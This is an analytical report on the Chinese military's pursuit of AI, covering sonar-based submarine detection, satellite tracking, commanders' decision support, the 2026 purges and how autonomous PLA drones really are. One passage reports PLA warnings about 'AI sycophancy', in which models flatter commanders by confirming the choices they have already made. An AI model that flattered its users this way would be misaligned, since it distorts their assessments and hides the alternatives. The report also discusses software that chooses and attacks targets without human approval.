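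The civilian technology is also similar. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China unveils AI fish-detection vessel with autonomous navigation* (2026) described an uncrewed boat, 5.7 metres long, that can run for 48 hours and reach 25 knots. It searches for shoals with AI-assisted sonar and sends their position to a mothership by satellite. A navy looking for small underwater vehicles would want much the same arrangement. However, a navy can tolerate far fewer mistakes than a fishing company, and its targets may be disguised as something else.

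### What it asked for under water

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, which keeps the searcher hidden. Active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can get a useful echo.

In several RFPs, PLA units sought AI that recognizes a submarine in sonar data. Other RFPs were for software to clean up faint sounds, help torpedoes home in on a target or build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. PLA units also sought data on the sea's background noise, saltiness and temperature, including the thermocline, a layer where temperature changes quickly with depth, which bends sound. One RFP was for a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of sea-surface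 height and temperature.

These measurements matter because the same submarine can be easy to hear in one place and almost inaudible in another. Stefanick reproduces Chinese naval researchers' estimates for American sensors listening for Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
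| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Even the large array might detect a slow submarine only within five kilometres. Chinese sensors would presumably do worse against quieter American submarines. Background noise in the deep central part of the South China Sea can also differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Over the longer term, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it examined.

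AI can help find submarines if it has enough data to learn from. Xinhua's *China's AI, robotics make splash from nearshore to open sea* (2026) reports that in June the Chinese Academy of Sciences' oceanography institute unveiled LangYa 2.0, a civilian model that forecasts typhoons, large eddies and waves below the surface. Eddies and underwater waves alter how sound travels, so better forecasts could help a sonar crew decide where to listen. But the institute's director, Wang Fan, called the ocean one of the least instrumented places on Earth and said marine data was sparse and expensive to collect.

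China is trying to fill that gap with permanent sensors. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a larger scheme with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In August 2025 China and Russia held anti-submarine drills in which their navies shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Graham and Singer regard the drills as an early demonstration of an automated "kill web", which goes further than the evidence. Sharing tracks with a partner is useful practice, but it does not show that the network can find an American submarine whose crew is trying to hide.

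### What it asked for in space

The PLA has reason to watch American satellites, which help US forces communicate and find targets and can also observe Chinese ships. A satellite is easier to find than a submarine because its orbit is predictable until it fires its thrusters. It is harder to tell what a satellite is for or to notice quickly that it has changed orbit.

In the RFPs, units asked for algorithms to calculate orbits, detect unusual changes in them, and work out which way a satellite is facing. Some wanted to predict a satellite's equipment and abilities. Others wanted software to let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. Such tools could help the PLA avoid a collision or protect its spacecraft, but also aim a weapon. China has already shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit, although it says it opposes an arms race in space. The rivalry between China and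 the United States in space is becoming more open. Lawrence (2026), in *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*, reported in December that a Chinese space test had come a month after Washington disclosed that it had orbital weapons of its own.

The space notices are shorter and vaguer than the others, and easy to misread. Several use the term 目标, which means "target" but can refer to any object that a sensor picks up. In computing, 目标检测 ("target detection") is the ordinary Chinese term for object detection, such as finding cars or faces in a picture. The researchers classed notices as targeting partly because they mentioned a "target", so the collection may somewhat overstate the PLA's interest in attacking satellites. They also included notices where it was unclear whether "algorithm" meant AI or standard orbital calculations.

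### Why most alarms would be false

A classifier that does well in the laboratory can be wrong most of the time at sea, because submarines are rare and other sources of noise are everywhere. Suppose a sonar network picks up 2,000 contacts and two of them are submarines. The classifier catches 90 per cent of submarines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On average, this gives:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alarms
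- 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20 false alarms
- 1.8 ÷ 21.8 = about 8 per cent of alarms that are real, or one in twelve

A commander who sent a helicopter to investigate every alarm would waste eleven flights out of twelve. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Stefanick calls this trade-off unavoidable, and notes that a search over a large area can involve thousands or millions of such decisions an hour. Tracking software can also join several false alarms into a plausible path for a submarine that does not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, it may lose the real submarine however much computing power it has.

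A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 90 per cent of the 1.8 real alarms, leaving 1.62, and 1 per cent of the 20 false ones, leaving 0.2. About nine in ten of the remaining alarms are then real. But the two sensors together catch only 81 per cent of submarines, compared with 90 per cent for the first alone.

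Sensors at sea are rarely independent, though. Two sonars in the same water pick up the same whales and fishing boats, and a layer of water that bends sound away from one may hide a submarine from both. Two classifiers trained on the same recordings will probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, about ten false alarms remain and only one alarm in seven is real.

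Sensors that use a different physical effect are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they tend to have short ranges. A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and a detector can pick this up from about one kilometre away. Some researchers claim a range of six kilometres for new quantum magnetometers, which is still very short compared with a strait 250 kilometres wide.

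### Decoys and other countermeasures

A decoy exploits this lack of independence, because it gives every sensor in range the same false signal. A simple one plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. This works better in shallow water, which strips out high frequencies that might reveal to a distant sensor that the sound is a recording. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more elaborate version, an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres.

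Generative AI could produce more varied false signals. Stefanick expects this to improve on existing decoys but doubts that it will be revolutionary, because an ordinary recording already works fairly well. Searchers can also improve their chance of exposing a small decoy by using a network that combines passive and active sonar, because the decoy may sound like a submarine but return a much weaker echo.

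Surface ships are harder to hide, but they can switch off their transmitters, and a cheap vessel fitted with radar reflectors can appear much larger than it is in satellite radar images. US forces could also jam or cut the links between China's sensors and its command posts, which would leave China aiming missiles at old positions. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception, in ways to defeat sensors and in forces that can keep operating when China finds them.

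### Whether AI is making the oceans transparent

Some analysts think submarines will soon be unable to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its subtitle that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, with AI directing the search and people supervising it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether the US Navy can afford to keep its submarines ahead of cheap uncrewed trackers indefinitely.

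A paper by a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute describes an AI system for hunting submarines that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. This figure is a projection, and its value depends on what the team assumed about the water, the submarine and the decoys. It also means little without the rate of false alarms. Western military experts doubt that the system is an immediate threat, the German broadcaster DW reported.

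The Star's *China tests powerful AI that could one day be used on submarines* (2026) reported deep-sea trials in the Philippine Basin in October. The work is on running AI aboard submarines, so it is not evidence that China can find American submarines.

The most detailed technical reviews are sceptical. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies most often discussed in this debate and found that only one, AI that processes passive sonar, could improve detection. Sanchez expects even those gains to be gradual. His earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explained why he rejected the others. Quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, while lasers and space-based sensors would need advances that he considers implausible in the foreseeable future. His judgement rests on unclassified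 research, so a secret breakthrough could prove it wrong.

Stefanick similarly concludes that published AI systems work best when they include knowledge of ocean physics, but still get worse as the submarine's sound sinks into the background noise. He also points out that searching for a moving target is slow. If one sweep of an area takes time *T*, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), which is 63 per cent after one sweep's worth of searching and 95 per cent after three. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so *T* is very long.

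Sanchez and Stefanick write mainly about missile submarines, which matter for nuclear deterrence and can stay far from China. Their reassurance applies much less to the attack submarines that would fight near Taiwan. Those submarines would have to enter waters where China can install fixed sensors, record background noise all year and send aircraft to check an alarm. Stefanick argues that AI will probably help a country defending its home waters more than it helps the intruder, because the defender can collect more training data.

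He also calculates how extra sensors change the odds. When two sides search for each other at random, each side's chance of succeeding first is its own detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. If China's sensors are three times as likely per day to detect an American submarine as the submarine is to find its target, China has a three in four chance of making the first detection.

The Guardian has suggested that the oceans may become transparent only in parts, with heavy surveillance of contested sea lanes and coastal waters while remote, deep areas stay obscure. This fits the technical evidence better than either fully transparent or fully opaque oceans. The PLA would then be increasingly likely to detect submarines that approach Taiwan through narrow or shallow passages, but would have little prospect of following them across the open Pacific.

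## AI advice for commanders

When the PLA tracks an American destroyer, a commander has to decide what to do about it. That means judging whether the ship is about to attack, choosing a unit to respond and checking that the unit has missiles ready. A decision support system does part of this work and gives the commander options. Many armed forces want such systems, but the PLA also wants them because Chinese leaders have doubted their officers' judgement for more than a decade.

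### From data to a recommendation

A typical system works in five steps:

1. It collects sensor tracks, intelligence reports and status reports from friendly units.
2. It estimates what the enemy is doing, for example whether a group of ships is leaving or preparing to launch aircraft.
3. It generates possible responses and discards the impossible ones, such as a strike by a unit that is out of range.
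4. It scores the remaining options, often by running each one through a simulation.
5. It shows the commander a ranked list to accept, change or reject.

The scores depend on values that somebody chose beforehand. Suppose a planner values the destroyer at 100 points and each missile at 20, and each missile has a 50 per cent chance of disabling the ship. One missile scores 50 − 20 = 30. Two have a 75 per cent chance and score 75 − 40 = 35, while three score 27.5, so the program recommends two. If the planner had valued the ship at 200 points, it would recommend three. A commander who sees only the final list may not realize that the recommendation depended on the value assigned to the ship.

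Some PLA writers want software to do more than advise. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications, quotes two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait. They propose that headquarters issue a live list of targets without choosing the weapons in advance. Software would compare the available weapons and assign them to targets, much as a taxi app matches drivers with passengers, then complete the attack "autonomously". The software would make these decisions itself unless a person had to approve each assignment.

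### Doubts about the officer corps

Since 2015 Chinese military leaders, including Xi, have complained that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. They call these failings the "five incapables". In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) describes how the PLA responded with more realistic exercises against specialized opposing units. She thinks the PLA has made real progress since then, although PLA commentators still say the problem is not fully resolved.

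Software could help with some of these weaknesses. A program that combines sensor data can help an officer judge a situation, and planning software can work out how to move troops. Software is less likely to help with the unexpected, because programs trained on past cases tend to do worst on new cases unlike them.

Probasco and colleagues suggest that distrust of officers may make decision support especially attractive to the PLA. In a Foreign Affairs essay, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the same three researchers warn that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* finds that PLA writers often treat AI as a substitute for the combat experience the PLA lacks, which may hide deeper problems in training and campaign planning. The complaints about officers are well documented,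 but the claim that they influence the PLA's purchases is an inference. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built decision support systems, and the volume of sensor data is reason enough to want one.

### What PLA units have asked for

Several of the RFPs concern events far from any battlefield. Probasco and colleagues found units seeking software to scan the press, social networks and business records and forecast unrest, political friction and natural disasters. One RFP called for a tool to record the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of events and predict "the future direction of such events". Others specified "deep web crawling", or a display that would map events using locations from news reports, commercial suppliers and governments. Such a system might follow reports of a dock strike in Taiwan and estimate whether the strike will spread to other ports.

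Other units wanted help with planning. At least one RFP was for a system to help operational-level commanders draw up plans in response to "major international and domestic events". Another described a set of large models working together on video, images, speech, text and code. Units also requested decision support for satellite operations under different kinds of space weather.

A third group of requests was for tools that connect intelligence to targets. One unit asked for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location". An officer using such a tool could select a radar station on a map and see the satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports about it together. Another RFP requested support for deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulation, with human or automated feedback.

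American projects also cover planning and targeting. According to Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, the PLA differs because it is also developing systems to identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate how adversaries think.

### What the PLA is known to use

The PLA has used computers in command for decades, starting with a trial in its missile force in 1973. It later introduced an "integrated command platform" to let the services share information. These systems give the PLA networks on which to run AI, but they are not evidence that AI now advises commanders. The public evidence on newer systems varies a great deal.

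| System | Public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of unrest from open sources | RFPs | PLA units wanted them |
| Joint command system from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation | Display at the 2024 Zhuhai air show | A supplier has a product to offer |
| "War Skull" | Wargames; reported operational use | It can play wargames; use by commanders is unconfirmed |
| AI for managing warehouses | Reports of use in army, navy and air force units | Some units use it, by the PLA's own account |

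The National University of Defense Technology built War Skull. Kania writes that it has reportedly moved from wargames to operational use, but her source is a December 2020 article from the university about the second version winning a simulated contest. The evidence for warehouse software is stronger, although mistakes in ordering stock are far less serious than mistakes about targets.

For now, outsiders have much stronger evidence that the PLA wants AI advice for its commanders than that commanders rely on it.

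### The "battle brain"

PLA researchers have in mind a more ambitious system, which Nouwens calls a "battle brain", that could help direct a whole battle. They regard it as the next major step but still a distant one. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses.

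The idea of using AI to advise commanders gained support in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading players at the board game Go. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from reliable results. In a war, the enemy hides, breaks patterns and may have goals the other side has not understood.

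The PLA hopes to use simulations to train its officers and to produce data for a future command system. But the simulations contain their designers' guesses about the enemy. If the designers assume that American ships stop fighting when they lose their satellite links, a system trained on that data will learn that attacking the links wins. Running more simulated battles will make the system better at beating the simulated enemy without correcting the assumption.

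Wang and colleagues judge that AI is well suited to finding and classifying targets but less suited to tactical decisions, because it lacks a robust model of how objects and people behave and what causes what. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote in late 2025, so their judgement is a poor guide to what a system built in the next few years could do. Even with better models, the PLA would still have too little data from real wars.

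### The purges of 2026

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By September the Politburo had expelled both men from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). They were the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience, and Liu's department plans operations.

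Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects these removals with the PLA's interest in AI. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, argues that both happen because Xi wants to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. Lim sees the purges as a way to remove people Xi distrusts, and AI as a way to make up for the lost experience.

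His evidence comes from more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. The counts measure how often certain wording appeared, because neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles by meaning.

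| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

Most of the increase in articles about the commander's authority comes from the growth in AI coverage. If their share of that coverage had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 in 2025 instead of 153. Articles covering both AI and command roughly tripled, and that growth accounts for even more of the increase. Still, the counts show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message about human authority.

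Lim also found that the articles defended human command on operational grounds, such as battlefield responsibility, more than 20 times as often as on grounds of party control. He does not conclude that officers were resisting the party, since an argument about professional responsibility can also serve political purposes.

### Whether word counts can show a common cause

Lim treats the newspaper's articles as evidence of a position that the PLA has repeatedly authorized, but he does not claim to know what officers believe. The Jamestown Foundation, which looked for hints of Zhang's fall in the same newspaper, calls reading party media "an inexact science".

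The counts are much weaker evidence about Xi's motives. Lim suggests that someone is imposing the replacement of commanders on the PLA against its stated position, but that position appears in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the CMC, which Xi chairs. If Xi wanted machines to replace commanders, it would be odd for the newspaper to print the opposite 153 times in a year. The articles could be a public reassurance that hides his real plan, but then outsiders could learn little about the plan from them.

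The timing is also inconclusive. National plans called for AI in command from 2017, and China Leadership Monitor dates the current wave of purges to July 2023, so the purges cannot have started the interest in AI. But an older distrust of officers could explain both, and the complaints from 2015 are consistent with that.

However, those complaints were about competence, and a leader worried mainly about competence had good reason to keep Zhang and Liu, two of his most experienced officers. Their removal fits a concern about loyalty better. The official explanations cite corruption and damage to the system that gives Xi final authority over the military, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). Pacific Forum's *Xi Jinping's Latest Purge* (2026) instead describes a conflict between Xi and Zhang over preparations for 2027. Either explanation could be true even if AI played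 no part.

Nouwens describes the link more cautiously than Lim, whose claim is about what has already happened. She argues that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyalty. Comparing purchases of decision support systems before and after the purges began would test Lim's claim better, but CSET's collection of RFPs starts only in January 2023.

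Lim's argument that Xi is willing to tolerate the vacancies has held up better. In August, Lim wrote that a single meeting of the party's Central Committee could refill the CMC, but according to ABC News, the committee met in October and left the seats empty. Xi is, however, filling lower-level operational posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) identified new theatre commanders in November from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. These appointments suggest that Xi still wants human commanders, if he has chosen them.

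### How false reports become bad advice

Lim's warning about data does not depend on his explanation of Xi's motives. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may be afraid to report bad news. A system that uses their reports will then base its advice on false information.

Suppose three missile brigades have 20 launchers each. Each brigade reports that 18 are ready, when only 12 are. The system counts 54 launchers and approves a plan that needs 50, but the PLA can fire from only 36. Comparing the three reports won't reveal the error, because each brigade has exaggerated for the same reason.

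The PLA's leaders know that false reporting happens. In late 2025 the CMC issued new disciplinary rules that warned about "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found the term for data fabrication six times in the *PLA Daily* in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, about 340 articles linked AI to data issues such as quality and sampling. None linked pressure from the purges to false data in military AI.

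He acknowledges that the newspaper may be unable to print such a criticism of Xi's campaign, but argues that this would still matter because an army cannot fix a problem it cannot discuss in its own press. That claim is too strong, because the PLA also has secret reports and inspections, and the CMC wrote rules against false reporting without any public debate about AI.

The danger is also greater for software that plans campaigns than for software that recognizes ships in radar images, because planning software relies on brigades' own reports of which units can fight and how much ammunition they have. Distrust of officers is therefore most likely to undermine planning software, which is supposed to compensate for weak officers.

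### Exercises, planted data and flattery

The PLA has little combat data, so it has to rely heavily on exercises and simulations, and even honest reports of these may not reflect real combat. *PLA Daily* writers call one result "high score, low ability", meaning that a program does well on tests that resemble its training and badly elsewhere. One article warned that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. The PLA also lacks much of the data it needs on foreign weapons, such as their radars' electronic signatures.

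An enemy could feed false data to a system that predicts crises from public sources by flooding social media with invented reports of troop movements. Bresnick and colleagues warn that this sort of deception could cause unintended escalation. Language models can also invent facts on their own, and a commander in a hurry may not notice.

Another danger is that models tell users what they want to hear. People who rate a model's answers during training often prefer answers that agree with them, so training can reward agreement over accuracy. In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned that this "AI sycophancy" could distort assessments, hide alternatives and confirm choices that a commander had already made, according to Liu's South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026). For example, a commander who asks for evidence that an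 American carrier is retreating may receive a convincing list, even though the same data could also mean that the carrier is turning to launch aircraft.

In 2022, PLA writers warned of an "information cocoon", in which software keeps showing officers more of what they have already seen. Deference to the software makes this worse. If the wording of a commander's question produces an answer that matches the commander's view, and the commander trusts the answer because it matches, that view has not been independently checked. The danger is greater for officers who know little about how AI works, a concern Wang and colleagues found among PLA writers.

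Too little trust can also be a problem. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that PLA commentators write of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency make people stop believing a system. A commander might then ignore good advice as well as bad. Warnings like these show that PLA writers understand many of the risks, but they do not show whether units have trained their officers to deal with them.

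American forces could also rely too heavily on AI. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) summarizes an essay Probasco published in August 2026 on how AI could affect human judgement in those forces. If both sides depend on AI to interpret events, they could misread each other, with the gravest consequences in a nuclear crisis. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington discuss responsible use of decision support with Beijing and rethink how it sends signals, since software may process them before people see them.

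### Lessons from the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran gave PLA writers an example of AI in a large campaign. Yuan (2026) cites the American and Israeli strikes, which devastated Iran's top leadership within hours, to show how deeply AI is now part of military operations. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a *PLA Daily* commentary called the war a "turning point" and the first time a military had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing the results.

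The commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, mainly to improve battlefield awareness. It pointed to existing systems for "active early warning", which can track an enemy, issue alerts and predict intentions. The interest in early warning makes sense after a campaign that killed leaders in its first hours.

But the outcome of the war does not show how much AI contributed, because the United States and Israel also had capable aircraft, precise weapons and good intelligence. American forces also have far more operational experience than the PLA, so buying similar software would not give Chinese commanders the same results.

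On 11 March, China's defence ministry publicly warned that relying too heavily on AI in decisions about lethal force could weaken accountability and ethics in war, and said humans should keep control. Morris and colleagues call this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing similar capabilities. The charge is fair if the ministry objects to military AI in general, but its wording would still allow AI to analyse intelligence and propose targets while a person makes the decision. The *PLA Daily* usually describes the PLA's own plans in the same way.

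### Party control and distrust of officers

Some evidence suggests that humans will stay in charge. The *PLA Daily* consistently argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The party has good reason to agree, because it can promote, monitor and punish an officer but cannot hold a program responsible. A leader who insists on personal authority over the military is also unlikely to hand major decisions to software he cannot question.

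The evidence that the PLA might give AI a larger role is mostly about incentives. A leadership that distrusts its officers may prefer advice that bypasses them, even if it is unreliable. Kania also finds that PLA thinkers have been pragmatic about human control, more often asking what works best in battle than treating it as an absolute requirement. If faster software began to win engagements, the PLA might accept less human involvement.

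The two views conflict less when "humans" are distinguished from "officers". AI could strengthen party control by moving decisions up the chain of command. A headquarters in Beijing could use software to follow individual brigades, compare their options and send them detailed orders. A human would still make the decision, but the brigade commander would have less say in it. Probasco and colleagues note that decision support can be used to centralize command in this way. Centralization would work against the PLA's efforts to teach front-line commanders to show initiative, and leave them poorly prepared if jamming cut them off from headquarters.

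A commander who formally keeps the final say may also be reluctant to overrule the software. An officer who does so and fails has to explain the choice alone, without the software's recommendation to point to. Under the threat of a purge, following the recommendation may seem safer. For now, the most likely result is that humans keep formal authority at every level, while senior headquarters gain control and junior officers become less willing to disagree with the software's recommendations.

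## Drones, swarms and their real degree of autonomy

Keeping a human in charge is harder when the weapon is a drone 200 kilometres away and the enemy is jamming its radio link. The PLA is developing many such drones, and their makers often call them intelligent or autonomous. Either word can describe a drone that follows a stored route or one that picks its own targets.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

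| | What the vehicle does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Follows commands sent by radio or cable | Steers, watches the camera and fires |
| Preprogrammed flight | Follows a stored route to stored coordinates | Picks the route and target before launch |
| Coordination | Adjusts its path and task to other vehicles | Sets the mission and usually the targets |
| Independent choice of targets | Searches an area, selects a target and attacks | Sets the area and type of target, then launches |

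A vehicle can do any of these without the others. Chinese light shows have put more than 10,000 drones in the air at once, but each one flies a stored path. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, uses decades-old technology to select its own targets without coordinating with other drones. It dives on any radar whose signal matches its stored list.

One flight can combine several kinds of autonomy. A drone might follow a stored route to Taiwan's coast, keep its distance from the drones around it, and then send video to an operator, who marks a radar truck. If the link then fails, tracking software can still guide the drone into the truck. The last seconds are automatic, but a person chose the target. If the software had searched the coast and selected the truck, the same attack would count as independent choice. Governments disagree about how much autonomy the law should allow.

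### How a swarm divides tasks and keeps formation

The drones in a swarm exchange data and adjust to one another, so an operator can direct the group without steering each drone. A central computer can do the calculations, but then the swarm depends on its link to that computer. Designers can avoid this dependence by spreading the calculations among the drones.

One common way for a swarm to divide up tasks is an auction. Each drone calculates a bid for each task, such as the distance it would have to fly, and broadcasts it. Suppose drone A is 2 kilometres from one radar and 3 from another, while drone B is 3 kilometres from the first and 8 from the second. If the nearest drone takes the first radar, A gets it and B has to fly 8 kilometres to the second, for a total of 10. Sending A to the second radar and B to the first takes only 6. To find the better plan, the drones have to compare all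 four distances, which requires more radio traffic. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the others can run the auction again.

To keep formation, each drone can follow three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for animating flocks of birds. It keeps clear of its nearest neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the group. Linking every pair of drones in a swarm of 96 would take 4,560 links, but if each drone exchanges data with only six neighbours, 288 are enough. A swarm may coordinate very well without choosing any targets, because an officer can still supply the list of radars to attack.

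### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

A swarm may rely on radio links to its operator, links between the drones, and satellite navigation. An enemy can jam all three, or "spoof" the navigation by sending false signals that make a drone miscalculate its position.

The link to the operator is usually the most vulnerable because it is the longest. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. With identical transmitters and a clear path, the signal a drone receives from a neighbour 200 metres away is 250,000 times stronger than the one from an operator 100 kilometres away. Directional antennas and relay aircraft reduce the difference, but a jammer may still cut off the operator while leaving the links between the drones intact, so that the swarm keeps working as a group without anyone commanding it.

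Designers have to decide in advance what drones will do if jamming cuts the link to their operators. The drones could fly home, but then the enemy could defeat them with a jammer alone. They could continue to stored coordinates, which works against a runway but not against a ship that has moved. Or their software could search for targets, which would let the attack continue but leave no person able to stop a mistake. For moving targets, militaries have an incentive to choose the last option.

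Some PLA writers make a similar argument. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article that identified jamming as a limit on drones in Ukraine and warned against relying too heavily on satellite links to pilot them. According to the article, AI would overcome these problems and let drones operate in swarms.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some drones in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the PLA has brought such drones into its exercises, according to a news summary (Militarnyi's *CSIS*, 2026). But the cables usually reach a few tens of kilometres at most, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres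 wide at its narrowest, so these drones would be more useful to troops who had already landed. FPRI's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) points to Chinese work on data links and protection against spoofing, which could also reduce the need for autonomy.

### One system for more than 80 aircraft

The RFP for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres), implies some automation. If one operator sent an instruction every ten seconds, each aircraft would receive one about every 13 minutes, far too rarely to steer it. The PLA would need many operators, stored routes or aircraft that coordinate with each other.

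Most high-capacity radio links need a clear line of sight. Because the earth curves, a ground station can reach a drone 320 kilometres away only if the drone is flying at roughly 6,000 metres or higher. A drone flying lower would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal.

None of this requires software that chooses targets. Probasco and colleagues write that this type of control can coordinate surveillance and missile attacks and pass data quickly from sensors to weapons. The requirement they describe would fit any of these uses. They left most RFPs for autonomous vehicles out of this study, so the notice may not be typical of the PLA's drone purchases.

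### What China has displayed, tested and fielded

| System | Public status in late 2026 | What is known about its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| FH-97A, a drone to fly with crewed fighters | Flight tests | Maker claims automatic attack after human authorization |
| Light fighter in crewed and uncrewed versions | Models only | Nothing demonstrated |
| Atlas, a truck-launched swarm | Shown on state television; use by regular units unconfirmed | Claimed coordination of 96 drones |
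| Jiutian, an aircraft that releases drones | First flight in December 2025 | Claimed coordination of 100 drones |
| *Sichuan*, a Type 076 assault ship | Sea trials in November 2025 | Depends on the drones it carries |
| Converted J-6 fighters | More than 200 reportedly converted | Automatic flight control |
| Armed ground robots | Paraded and exhibited | Independent choice of targets not shown |
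| Large undersea vehicles | Paraded | Must navigate without constant control |

A "loyal wingman" is a drone that flies with a crewed fighter and carries extra sensors or weapons. According to The Washington Times (2026), an article in the PLA's newspaper in September 2025 predicted that drone formations would support crewed aircraft in this way. The Washington Times calls the article an "internal" report, but the PLA published it openly.

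The FH-97A is the clearest case of progress. Newdick (2026), in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, reports that it has gone from a display model in 2022 to flight tests. It carries air force markings, which, if authentic, may mean that the air force is evaluating it. Its maker says it can find and attack targets by itself once a human has authorized the action. That could mean approving an attack on one particular aircraft, or on any enemy aircraft in a given area, in which case the software would choose the target.

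Other wingman projects are harder to judge. The 2024 Zhuhai air show featured a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control such drones, according to the Department of War. The real aircraft flew over Beijing in the September 2025 parade, but a flypast cannot show whether its crew can direct drones in combat. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) describes only models. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that one of two stealth drones at the December 2026 Zhuhai air show had also appeared in the parade. Chinese internet users had guessed that the two might be wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft or target drones, so their role is uncertain and their autonomy even more so.

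According to state television, one Atlas launcher releases 48 drones and one command system coordinates 96, which suggests two launchers per command system. At Zhuhai in 2024, the Pentagon had seen truck-mounted launch pods and modules for releasing swarms from aircraft. The ship *Sichuan* has an electromagnetic catapult for launching heavier aircraft. Pictures from February 2026 show it with what was probably a GJ-21, a large stealth drone.

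The PLA's September 2025 parade also included armed ground robots and two large undersea vehicles, marked AJX002 and HSU100. At Zhuhai in 2026, the state arms maker Norinco exhibited a squad of four-legged "robot wolves". *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026) describes them as carrying sensors, robotic arms, rifles or rocket launchers. The robots need a good deal of automation to walk over rough ground, but a soldier could still aim and fire their weapons.

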